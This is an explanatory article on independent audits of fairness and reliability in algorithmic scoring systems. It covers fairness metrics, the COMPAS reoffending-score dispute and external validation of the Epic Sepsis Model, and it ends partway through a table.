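# Independent audits of fairness and reliability in high-stakes scoring systems

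## What an independent audit of a scoring system examines

A scoring system is software or a fixed rule that gives each person a number or category for use in a decision about them. Benefits agencies score claims for risk of fraud, courts score defendants for risk of reoffending, hospitals score patients for risk of sudden decline, and employers score applicants for fit with a job. In an independent audit, people outside the organisation that runs the system examine its reliability, which is roughly whether the scores are good enough to base decisions on, and its fairness. To assess fairness, auditors usually check whether errors and burdens fall harder on some groups than on others, especially groups that share a protected characteristic, which is an attribute such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment.

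Fairness and reliability can each be measured in more than one way. A system can pass one test of fairness and fail another on the same data, so much of the skill in reading an audit is knowing which measure the auditor computed, and from what.

### How a score becomes a decision

For example, a benefits agency that wants to find claims containing mistakes starts with data about past claims and the people who made them. For each past claim, it needs an outcome label that records what the score should predict, in this case whether a caseworker found a mistake. A model, which can be anything from a hand-written points list to a machine-learning program, turns the facts into a score. The agency picks a threshold and flags every claim that scores above it. A caseworker then looks at each flagged claim and decides whether to investigate. As a consequence, the claimant may wait longer for the money,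 have to hand over bank statements, or lose the benefit.

A fault at any one of these points can spoil the result even if the rest works well. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe a child-welfare system that their organisation, Eticas, audited in 2019 and 2020 in a Latin American country they cannot name. The system scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven administrative sources. Each month it produces lists for local childhood offices, with alerts for children in the top 5% of estimated risk. Its stated purpose is to find children whose rights are at risk, but its label is entry into a protection programme that separates the child from the family. Many badly treated children never enter one, because the programme is full, a judge decides otherwise, or nobody brings the case to the agency. The alerts therefore steer caseworkers towards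 children who resemble the agency's past cases. A better model or a different threshold would not fix this, because the fault is in the label.

Thresholds vary too. The same auditors examined Robot Laura, which warns staff in Brazilian hospitals about patients likely to deteriorate. Each hospital's medical team negotiates its own alert thresholds, so identical software can behave quite differently from one hospital to another. This is one reason to distinguish the vendor, the firm that builds a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it on people.

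### The basic measures, worked once

Suppose the agency scores 1,000 claims from two groups of claimants and then checks every claim in full. If it investigated only flagged claims, it would never learn how many mistakes it missed. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Mistake, flagged | 36 | 56 | 92 |
| Mistake, not flagged | 24 | 24 | 48 |
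| No mistake, flagged | 54 | 64 | 118 |
| No mistake, not flagged | 486 | 256 | 742 |
| Base rate (mistakes ÷ claims) | 60/600 = 10% | 80/400 = 20% | 14% |
| Selection rate (flags ÷ claims) | 90/600 = 15% | 120/400 = 30% | 21% |
| False positive rate (wrong flags ÷ claims without a mistake) | 54/540 = 10% | 64/320 = 20% | 14% |
| False negative rate (missed mistakes ÷ claims with a mistake) | 24/60 = 40% | 24/80 = 30% | 34% |
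| Precision (correct flags ÷ all flags) | 36/90 = 40% | 56/120 = 47% | 44% |

The table omits overall accuracy because a system that flagged no claims would score higher than this one. Most claims contain no mistake, so flagging none would be right for 86% of them, while this system is right for 83% (834 of 1,000).

The system flags members of group B at twice the rate of group A. This may be partly because the base rate of mistakes is also twice as high in group B. But the false positive rate, which covers only claimants who filled in the form correctly, is also twice as high, at 20% in group B and 10% in group A. The agency could reply that its flags are slightly more precise for group B, meaning that they are correct slightly more often, so a caseworker has no reason to discount them. Both sides' calculations are correct. When base rates differ, an imperfect system generally cannot equalise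 all of these measures at once, which is what the dispute over the COMPAS reoffending score was about.

Researchers have names for some of these comparisons. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) defines statistical parity as equal selection rates across groups. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates across groups (the true positive rate is 100% minus the false negative rate). The invented system meets neither standard.

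The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For group A that is 15/30, or 0.5. In 1978, US employment regulators set a cut-off for this ratio in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a guidance document on hiring software, gives an example in which 80 White and 40 Black applicants take a personality test. If 48 White and 12 Black applicants advance, the selection rates are 60% and 30%, and the ratio is 0.5. That could be evidence of discrimination, though the document also calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

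An impact ratio is close to meaningless unless the auditor states which outcome it compares, because the ratio for a favorable outcome can differ from the ratio for an unfavorable one. Being selected is good for a job applicant, while being flagged for fraud is bad for a claimant. The invented agency flags 15% of group A's claims and 30% of group B's, which gives a ratio of 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold. If the auditor instead compares the shares of claims not flagged, 85% and 70%, the ratio is 0.82, which passes.

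The other difficulty is sample size. If the invented agency had only 100 claims, with 9 flags among 60 people and 12 among 40, the ratio would still be 0.5. But by a standard significance test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 times in 100, above the conventional limit of 5. Under the EEOC text, a ratio below 0.8 may not count where the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.8 may count where the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Ferrara argues against fixed cut-offs in general because they produce false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones, and proposes hypothesis tests that adapt to the size of the group.

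Legal support for the four-fifths rule is weakening in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that the guidelines containing the rule are unconstitutional because they allow for liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The department acknowledged that the guidelines were still in effect. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed them from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind them through a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not change the statute, so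 private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue over unequal effects and would still need a way to measure them.

### Five meanings of reliability

The table shows what happened at one threshold. Evaluating the scores themselves involves several further questions, and the same system can do well on some and poorly on others.

An audit checks whether the score ranks cases correctly, usually by measuring the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three claims with mistakes score 80, 60 and 30, and two claims without mistakes score 50 and 20. The claim with the mistake scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 30 against 50), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

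The child-welfare model had an AUC of 0.94, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that at the threshold that triggers alerts, it caught 73% of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. AUC compares one person who has the outcome with one who doesn't, so it doesn't depend on the base rate and wasn't inflated by the rarity of separation, as they suggest. For the same reason, it doesn't show caseworkers how few alerts will be correct. About 3 in every 1,000 children are separated. Alerts for the top 5% would flag 50 of those 1,000 children, including roughly two of the three who end up separated. Precision is then about 4%, a figure that the paper doesn't give but that follows from the ones it does.

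An audit checks calibration, which is how closely predicted frequencies match events. Of the people whom a system scores at 20%, about 20% should have the outcome. Robot Laura predicted that 31.2% of men would die in hospital, and 17.4% did. For women, it predicted 26.2%, and 12.3% died. The over-prediction was deliberate because it held missed cases to between 5% and 6%, and a hospital might reasonably accept more false alarms in exchange. But the false alarms were unevenly distributed. Among patients aged 18 to 39, precision was 67.9% for men and 39.3% for women.

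An audit examines validity, which is whether the score measures the right thing. The EEOC guidelines accept three kinds of evidence for it in hiring. An employer can show with data that scores correlate with important elements of job performance (criterion-related validity), that the content of a test represents the work (content validity), or that the test measures a trait that matters for doing the job well (construct validity). AUC can't replace this evidence because it measures how well the score predicts the outcome label, not whether the label is the right one. The developers of the child-welfare model had five candidate labels, and according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, they chose the one the model could predict best rather than the one closest to a violation of a child's rights. Choosing a label this way almost guarantees a high AUC, whether or not the label is valid.

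Stability is whether performance holds in new places, in later years and for new kinds of people. The same audit found that the developers had left children aged 16 and 17, and children with no information about their parents, out of both training and testing, yet the deployed system scored them every month.

Finally, an audit examines repeatability, which is whether the same input gives the same score. A fixed formula always does this, but software that interprets free text, video or uploaded files may not, and an unannounced update by the vendor can change everyone's score at once. Auditors can easily test repeatability by submitting the same person's information twice.

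### Who does the auditing

Writers on auditing classify auditors by their ties to the system's owner, but they disagree about who counts as a second party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) includes the developer's contractors, such as the big consulting firms. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) uses the term for another team in the same organisation, a related organisation or a customer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses it for the other side of a contract, such as a public body checking a product it is buying. It also notes that some people would call a hired consultant a third party, even though the fee makes the consultant's independence doubtful.

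The simplest way to classify audits is by who initiated them. In an internal audit, an organisation examines its own system. In a second-party audit, the system's owner or funder commissions outsiders to examine it. In a third-party audit, outsiders examine it on their own initiative or under a legal mandate. Some audits are hard to classify. The Inter-American Development Bank, which was neither the developer nor a hospital, commissioned the audit of Robot Laura, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard call this audit second-party in their text and third-party in a table. Knowing who paid for an audit and who could block its publication is more useful than either label.

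Commissioned auditors tend to get access to the system, while outsiders tend to be free to publish what they find. The child-welfare audit had broad access to data because an international funder had asked for it, but the commissioning institutions never released the report. Amnesty International tried, on its own initiative, to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to link people's records. It never got access, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead of an audit. Researchers from the University of Buenos Aires got further with a system in Salta, Argentina, that predicted adolescent pregnancy. They reverse-engineered its published methodology and found contaminated training data.

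*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter about paid auditors and treats contractors without robust safeguards against conflicts of interest as internal. The possible safeguards it lists include a ban on selling the client other services, legal liability for false assurance, and letting the government pick the auditor. Financial auditing has faced the same problem, since the client pays there too.

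### What the auditor gets to see

An auditor with the least access, commonly called black-box access, sees only a system's outputs. The auditor either submits inputs and observes the results or just receives a record of past results. Even a very sparse record can be useful evidence. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the fraud detection algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used for childcare allowance. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reports that the institute had only counts of right and wrong decisions by gender, much like those in the invented table above, and that its analysis was used in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination.

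An auditor can do much more with scores linked to data on individuals, such as choosing the groups, trying other thresholds and looking for explanations. Journalists at ProPublica obtained such data on COMPAS through a public records request, and researchers studying a risk score used by the US immigration enforcement agency got theirs through court orders. The data must show which group each person belongs to, which many deployers do not record or will not share. Removing group membership from the model does not solve the problem of unequal scores. The child-welfare developers deliberately left out indigenous status, but indigenous children still received higher predicted risk, presumably because other variables acted as proxies, standing in for indigenous status as an address can for ethnicity.

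How far the result can be trusted again depends on sample size. Zaccour and colleagues trained a model on the records of more than 25,000 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, then gave a simulated auditor smaller and smaller samples. The true gap in selection rates was 7 percentage points to the disadvantage of Black parolees. More than a tenth of samples of 1,000 people, and a quarter of samples of 500, showed a gap in the opposite direction. An owner who hands over a few hundred records can therefore look cooperative while leaving the auditor worse informed than before. Goyal, Cen and Ho found that more data helps this kind of measurement more than deeper access to the model does (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

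Access to code and model internals (white-box, or grey-box if partial) lets auditors see how a system calculates a score. The child-welfare auditors found that the model gave heavy weight to substance abuse by the mother, although it appeared in only 0.3% of the training data, too rarely to estimate its effect well. Outsiders without such access sometimes build a copy of the model. In 2023 the French group La Quadrature du Net reconstructed the fraud model of the national family allowance fund, knowing only its objective function, the quantity that training tries to optimise, and tested the copy on invented claimants. The results depend on how closely the copy matches the original.

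Finally, an audit examines the system's methodology documents and internal evaluations and interviews the people who made the design choices, which researchers sometimes call outside-the-box access. This access is easy to undervalue, but it lets auditors learn things a file of scores would not show, such as why the child-welfare developers preferred one label to four others, or what a caseworker does when an alert arrives.

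### From scoping to follow-up

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social media platform's published code, lists the five stages of SMACTR, a framework for organisations that audit their own systems: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Outside auditors follow much the same sequence. They choose the decision, groups and possible harms to examine. They find out who built the system, who uses it and where a human can overrule it. They gather the documents, data and code, then run the tests, weigh the results against the system's purpose, and write recommendations.

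SMACTR assumes that the system's owner cooperates, but outside auditors often lack that cooperation. The auditors of X had only part of the codebase and no engineers to ask, and they kept an inventory of dead ends, the points where they could not trace the system any further. Such a list is useful in any audit because without it readers cannot tell which parts passed and which were never examined.

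The last stage, follow-up, is the one most likely to be missing. Besides their audits, Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, each ending in a report on risks and remedies, with follow-up. The development teams were willing to make the changes but had no incentive to, and whether they did depended on their own commitment and money. The auditors of the child-welfare system delivered their report in March 2020. They recommended, among other things, that the ministry tell every user what the label really was and put the 73% detection rate ahead of the 0.94. Because nobody published the report, the auditors cannot say whether the ministry adopted any of their recommendations, and they assume that the system is still scoring children.

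## COMPAS: a reoffending score and the dispute over how to measure bias

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial scoring system that American courts, jails and probation services use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. In May 2016, journalists at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported that its errors disadvantaged Black defendants more than white ones. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that the scores were equally trustworthy for both groups. Within months, researchers proved that both claims could be true at once. They also showed that better software would not remove the conflict as long as the two groups had different rearrest rates, unless its predictions were perfect.

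A COMPAS assessment takes about an hour and covers 137 items, from criminal history to family, friends and attitudes, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Tool Profile*. The software uses some of the answers to rank each person against a reference population on a scale of 1 to 10, so a score of 7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of reoffending. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

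### An audit from public records

In 2014 the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, warned that risk scores might be adding bias to the courts and called on the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not, so Angwin, Larson and colleagues published their own study for ProPublica, *Machine Bias* (2016). They had little independent evidence to build on. A 2013 review of 19 risk tools by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh had found that most had only one or two American validation studies, often conducted by the tool's developers.

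The journalists chose Broward County, Florida, because it is large, used COMPAS in deciding whom to release before trial, and is subject to a strong open-records law. At their request, the sheriff's office provided the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, and matched the two sets by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% had errors. The journalists were able to compare scores with outcomes without ever seeing the formula.

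Their outcome label was a new arrest within two years, a definition they took from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. They left out traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date, and charges for crimes that predated the score, but they counted other minor offences, such as driving with an expired licence. They treated any medium or high score as a flag because, according to the same guide, supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones.

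| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among those with a new arrest, it had given a low score to 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones. Critics thought the threshold for flagging was too low. ProPublica also calculated the false positive rates counting only high scores as flags. They were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger ratio.

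The article opens with two petty thefts. An 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and a scooter with a friend scored 8, while a 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery scored 3 after shoplifting $86 worth of tools. Only the man went on to commit another crime. The two cases illustrate both kinds of error, but the journalists chose them for their contrast, and the evidence is in the table.

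In the same data, 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A high score therefore meant a lower risk of reoffending for women than for men, which is a failure of calibration. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's researchers argued that ProPublica had used the wrong test. They proposed comparing precision across groups and showed that COMPAS passed (Chouldechova, 2017, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*). Other critics checked calibration by race, and COMPAS passed that too. ProPublica's own table supports Northpointe's claim about precision, which was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones. As with the invented benefits agency, when precision is equal, a judge has no reason to read the same score differently depending on a defendant's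 race.

A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the chance of being wrongly flagged as high risk. In Broward County, that chance was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and the Black defendants had done nothing to deserve the difference. Both concerns are reasonable, and it would be natural to expect a well-made score to satisfy both.

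### Why both sides could be right

It generally can't, for reasons of arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN of them have a new arrest, and the score flags a share 1 − FNR of those, where FNR is the false negative rate. That gives pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. Precision, written PPV for positive predictive value, determines how many wrong flags come with them, because for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by (1 − p)N, the number of people with no new arrest, gives the false positive rate:

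FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in two groups of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50% and 30%. In the first group, 500 people are arrested again, and the score flags 300 of them. At 60% precision, it also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who are not arrested again, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 300 people are arrested again, and the score flags 180 of them. It also wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 17%. The false positive rate is more than twice as high in the first group, although precision and the false negative rate are the same in both.

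Chouldechova, who published this equation, concluded that when base rates differ, any score with equal precision across groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. The equation doesn't determine how large each imbalance has to be. If COMPAS had missed 48% of the Black defendants who were rearrested, the same share as for white defendants, and kept its 63% precision, its false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 33%. The actual rate was 45% because COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who were rearrested, compared with 52% of the white defendants who were.

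Chouldechova calculates that if the system's owner lowered the Black false positive rate to match the white one while keeping precision equal for both groups, the system would miss around 70% of Black reoffenders. She prefers, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. This protects people who won't reoffend, but the same score then has different consequences depending on race, which Northpointe's test was meant to rule out.

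The effect of the imbalance depends on what a court does with a flag. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives the minimum penalty to everyone with a low score and the maximum to everyone else. Among people who don't reoffend, the groups' average penalties then differ by the gap between the minimum and maximum multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the penalties were release and a year in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend an average of about 11 weeks longer in jail than their white counterparts. If a flag instead brought help with housing or drug treatment, the same error rates would give them more of that help.

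Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities, with no threshold involved. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: the scores are calibrated for each group taken separately.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
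- Balance for the negative class: people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same base rate. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. A group with base rate p then has an average score of px + (1 − p)y. Calibration requires this average to equal p, so p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. If prediction is perfect, x is 1 and y is 0, and every value of p satisfies the equation. Otherwise only one value of p does, so both groups must have the same base rate.

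Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as well as a computer's.

### An error in ProPublica's data

ProPublica published its data, which became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. The data contained a basic mistake that nobody seems to have reported for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the dates when defendants took the assessment.

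The criminal records stopped on 1 April 2016, so two years of follow-up were possible only for people assessed by 1 April 2014. ProPublica applied that cut-off to people with no new arrest but kept anyone rearrested within two years, whatever their assessment date. Its file of 7,214 people therefore included 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded. Without them, the overall reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

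The correction affects the two sides' evidence differently. The rates below follow from Barenstein's counts.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Precision | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

Removing the 998 surplus people can't change the false positive rates, because those rates involve only people without a new arrest, and all 998 had one. The false negative rates hardly change, because the 998 had much the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's measure, precision, is affected more. It falls in both groups, to just under half for white defendants, and the gap between the groups widens from 4 percentage points to 6. By a standard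 significance test, chance could just about explain the original gap but is unlikely to explain the corrected one.

Northpointe used the same files for its rebuttal and missed the error, though it criticized ProPublica's samples on other grounds. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends one of the analyses by explaining that it included only people with two years of data, a rule that ProPublica had failed to apply to reoffenders.

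Barenstein also noticed that ProPublica had, for no evident reason, dropped the last 756 people on its list, and that it had computed defendants' ages as of April 2016 instead of the day of the assessment. He thought the main error might have limited practical importance, and it does matter little for the racial gap in error rates. It matters more for estimates of how often people reoffend that were made from the file. Outsiders could find the mistake only because ProPublica had published its data.

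### Arrest is not offending

Every figure so far treats a new arrest as a new crime. Many crimes go unsolved, and police look harder for some than for others. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics from 2015 showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives had presumably reoffended without getting caught. Similar problems arise with benefit claims, where a mistake comes to light only if somebody investigates, and with medical scores that use cost as a stand-in for need.

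Comparisons between groups might still be valid if police caught offenders at the same rate in every group. But there is ample evidence that they don't for drug and traffic offences, and that members of racial minorities are more likely to be arrested for them. Researchers who validate risk scores have therefore often relied on arrests for violent crime, on the theory that police have less discretion in those cases.

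Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested that theory on police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. For murder and rape, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates once the researchers controlled for state. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders more often. Much of that difference came from lower arrest rates in places with a larger share of Black offenders. The researchers suggest that police may put fewer resources into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, and that Black residents with a long experience of discriminatory policing may be less willing to cooperate.

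So the bias in the label probably runs in opposite directions for different crimes. ProPublica's general measure combined them all, from assault to minor traffic crimes, and nobody can tell from the Broward data which direction the overall bias runs. There is also no simple way to adjust for it. When Fogliato and colleagues used regression to isolate the effect of the offender's race on the chance of arrest, the direction of the effect depended on which crimes were in the sample. Their records also include only crimes that the police knew about.

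The difference between rearrest and offending also affects how the incompatibility results apply to COMPAS. The proofs hold for any outcome, but the base rates of 51% and 39% are rates of rearrest. The gap in actual offending could be smaller or larger, and a score that predicts rearrest with equal precision for both groups might not do so for crime. Chouldechova noted this limit of her own analysis in 2017. It seems a more serious objection to both sides than any they raised about each other's statistics.

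### Age, simple rules and lay people

ProPublica also claimed that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, even after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history, the charge and later arrests. This is a stronger accusation than that of unequal error rates, since it suggests that the formula treats similar people differently. But the evidence for it is weaker, because ProPublica's model adjusted for age, the strongest predictor of a higher score, by sorting people into only three brackets.

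Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula from the public data. They found that the score seems to depend nonlinearly on age, and that what remained after they subtracted the age effect did not necessarily depend on race. Because the formula is secret, this is also an inference, and it does not change the error rates. They were at least as worried that COMPAS scores may often be miscalculated, which they suspected because some defendants with long records had low scores. Defendants can't easily check for such mistakes without the formula.

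A court might not need to buy COMPAS if the score depends mainly on age and criminal record. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in *Science Advances* in 2018 that people recruited online, with no training in criminal justice, predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS after reading a short description of each defendant. A simple model using only age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate. The vendor, by then renamed equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the study wrongly described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs, when most of those items measure a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. It also objected that the study had no independent validation sample. The correction about inputs is fair, but it does little to defend the product, because a simple rule can be expected to match a risk score that uses only a handful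 of facts.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) examines whether COMPAS predicts rearrest any better than it predicts being under 25. In the Broward data, the AUC was 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. The paper also proposes a formal test, which compares the score's prediction errors for two outcomes after recalibrating it for each. The test did not show that COMPAS predicts rearrest better than youth, and it narrowly failed to show that COMPAS predicts rearrest better than race. The paper treats these results as inconclusive. The age result calls for extra caution because prediction errors tend to be smaller for a rarer outcome, even when the score ranks people no better, and being under 25 is rarer than rearrest in these data. The nearly equal AUCs are easier to interpret, and they are a problem for the vendor even without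 the formal test.

None of this shows that judges would do better without the score. Chouldechova cites a large literature in which statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals, and she warns against abandoning them because of bad headlines. ProPublica's data can't be used to compare COMPAS with judges because they contain no predictions by judges. They also contain little information about defendants who stayed in jail and had no chance to reoffend.

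### What changed, and where COMPAS is now

The dispute settled the mathematics but not the choice of fairness measure. An auditor who reports equal precision or unequal error rates must still justify that choice to show that a score is fair or unfair. Neither theorem provides the justification. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend one definition over another, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The dispute also left open how to treat other groups. It mostly concerned differences between Black and white defendants, and *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) later reported evidence of disparate impact on Hispanic defendants.

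In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant in Wisconsin argued that a judge had violated his right to due process by considering his COMPAS score, partly because he couldn't examine the secret formula. The state's supreme court rejected his argument but required written warnings with every score used at sentencing. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) reproduces these warnings. They must inform judges that the vendor keeps the weighting of factors secret, that some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk, that the tool needs constant monitoring, and that nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population.

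In the thesis *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) used data from Wisconsin's corrections department and found COMPAS valid at a general level, but still called for rigorous external validation. Loudermilk Bhatia also found that risk levels may not correspond to sentence length, which suggests that judges often depart from the score.

The vendor, equivant, still sells COMPAS and describes it as "nationally validated" on a product page, *Risk Needs Assessments*. National validation gives a particular county little assurance, because risk tools often predict less well in new places than where their developers first tested them. Severson (2026) makes this point in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft report for a jail in New Mexico. According to Severson, hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS, and the weights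 in its formula are still secret.

Unlike Broward County, the New Mexico jail uses COMPAS to decide how securely to house people, and staff assess them within 72 hours of admission. Severson therefore tested the scores against misconduct inside the jail. The final sample had 40,170 bookings from 2021 to 2024, and 14.4% of them involved at least one recorded infraction. Recorded infractions have a weakness much like that of arrests, since they depend on what guards notice and write down, and guards may well watch people in maximum security more closely. Severson left out the roughly 5% of cases in which staff had overruled COMPAS, and planned to compare the tool's performance by sex and age group, but not by race.

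## A sepsis score and a child-welfare score: testing reliability

Like the jail in New Mexico, a hospital that buys a risk score can't assume that it will work on its own patients. The standard check is external validation, in which researchers test a finished model on people whose records weren't used to develop it, preferably without the developer's involvement. For a sepsis score in use at hundreds of American hospitals, external validation gave much worse results than the developer's own tests, mainly because the developer and the outside researchers differed on what to count as sepsis and when to count it.

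### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems sells the health records software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use, according to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 Epic released a model that uses each patient's electronic record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The model recalculates the score several times an hour and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold.

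In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, Michigan Medicine. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%. The AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught 18% of the cases, so the alerts were only modestly better than chance.

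An alert is most useful when clinicians haven't already acted. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. They made up 7% of the sepsis cases and one in every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that hospitals have to tune the threshold before using the model. It also said that staff might have missed the 183 patients without the model. However, Michigan Medicine's operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6 for the hospital's own alerts, and Epic recommended a range of 5 to 8, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models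 before Onset of Treatment*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds it missed at 6. The AUC would not have changed, because it covers all thresholds.

Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests covering 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals, almost entirely because of real differences rather than chance. One study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common.

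### Predicting what the doctor already knows

Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh told Malcom that hospitals bill for sepsis in different ways, and that Epic had essentially modelled the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. He thought Epic's definition was of little clinical use, though he didn't call its analysis wrong. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and counted only scores from before onset.

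The timing matters because the model's inputs include antibiotics. When a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes them, the score can rise. An evaluator who counts that later score as a prediction credits the model with the doctor's diagnosis, a problem researchers call label leakage.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much the timing of the score mattered, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off point, then moved the cut-off earlier.

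| Scores counted | AUC | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
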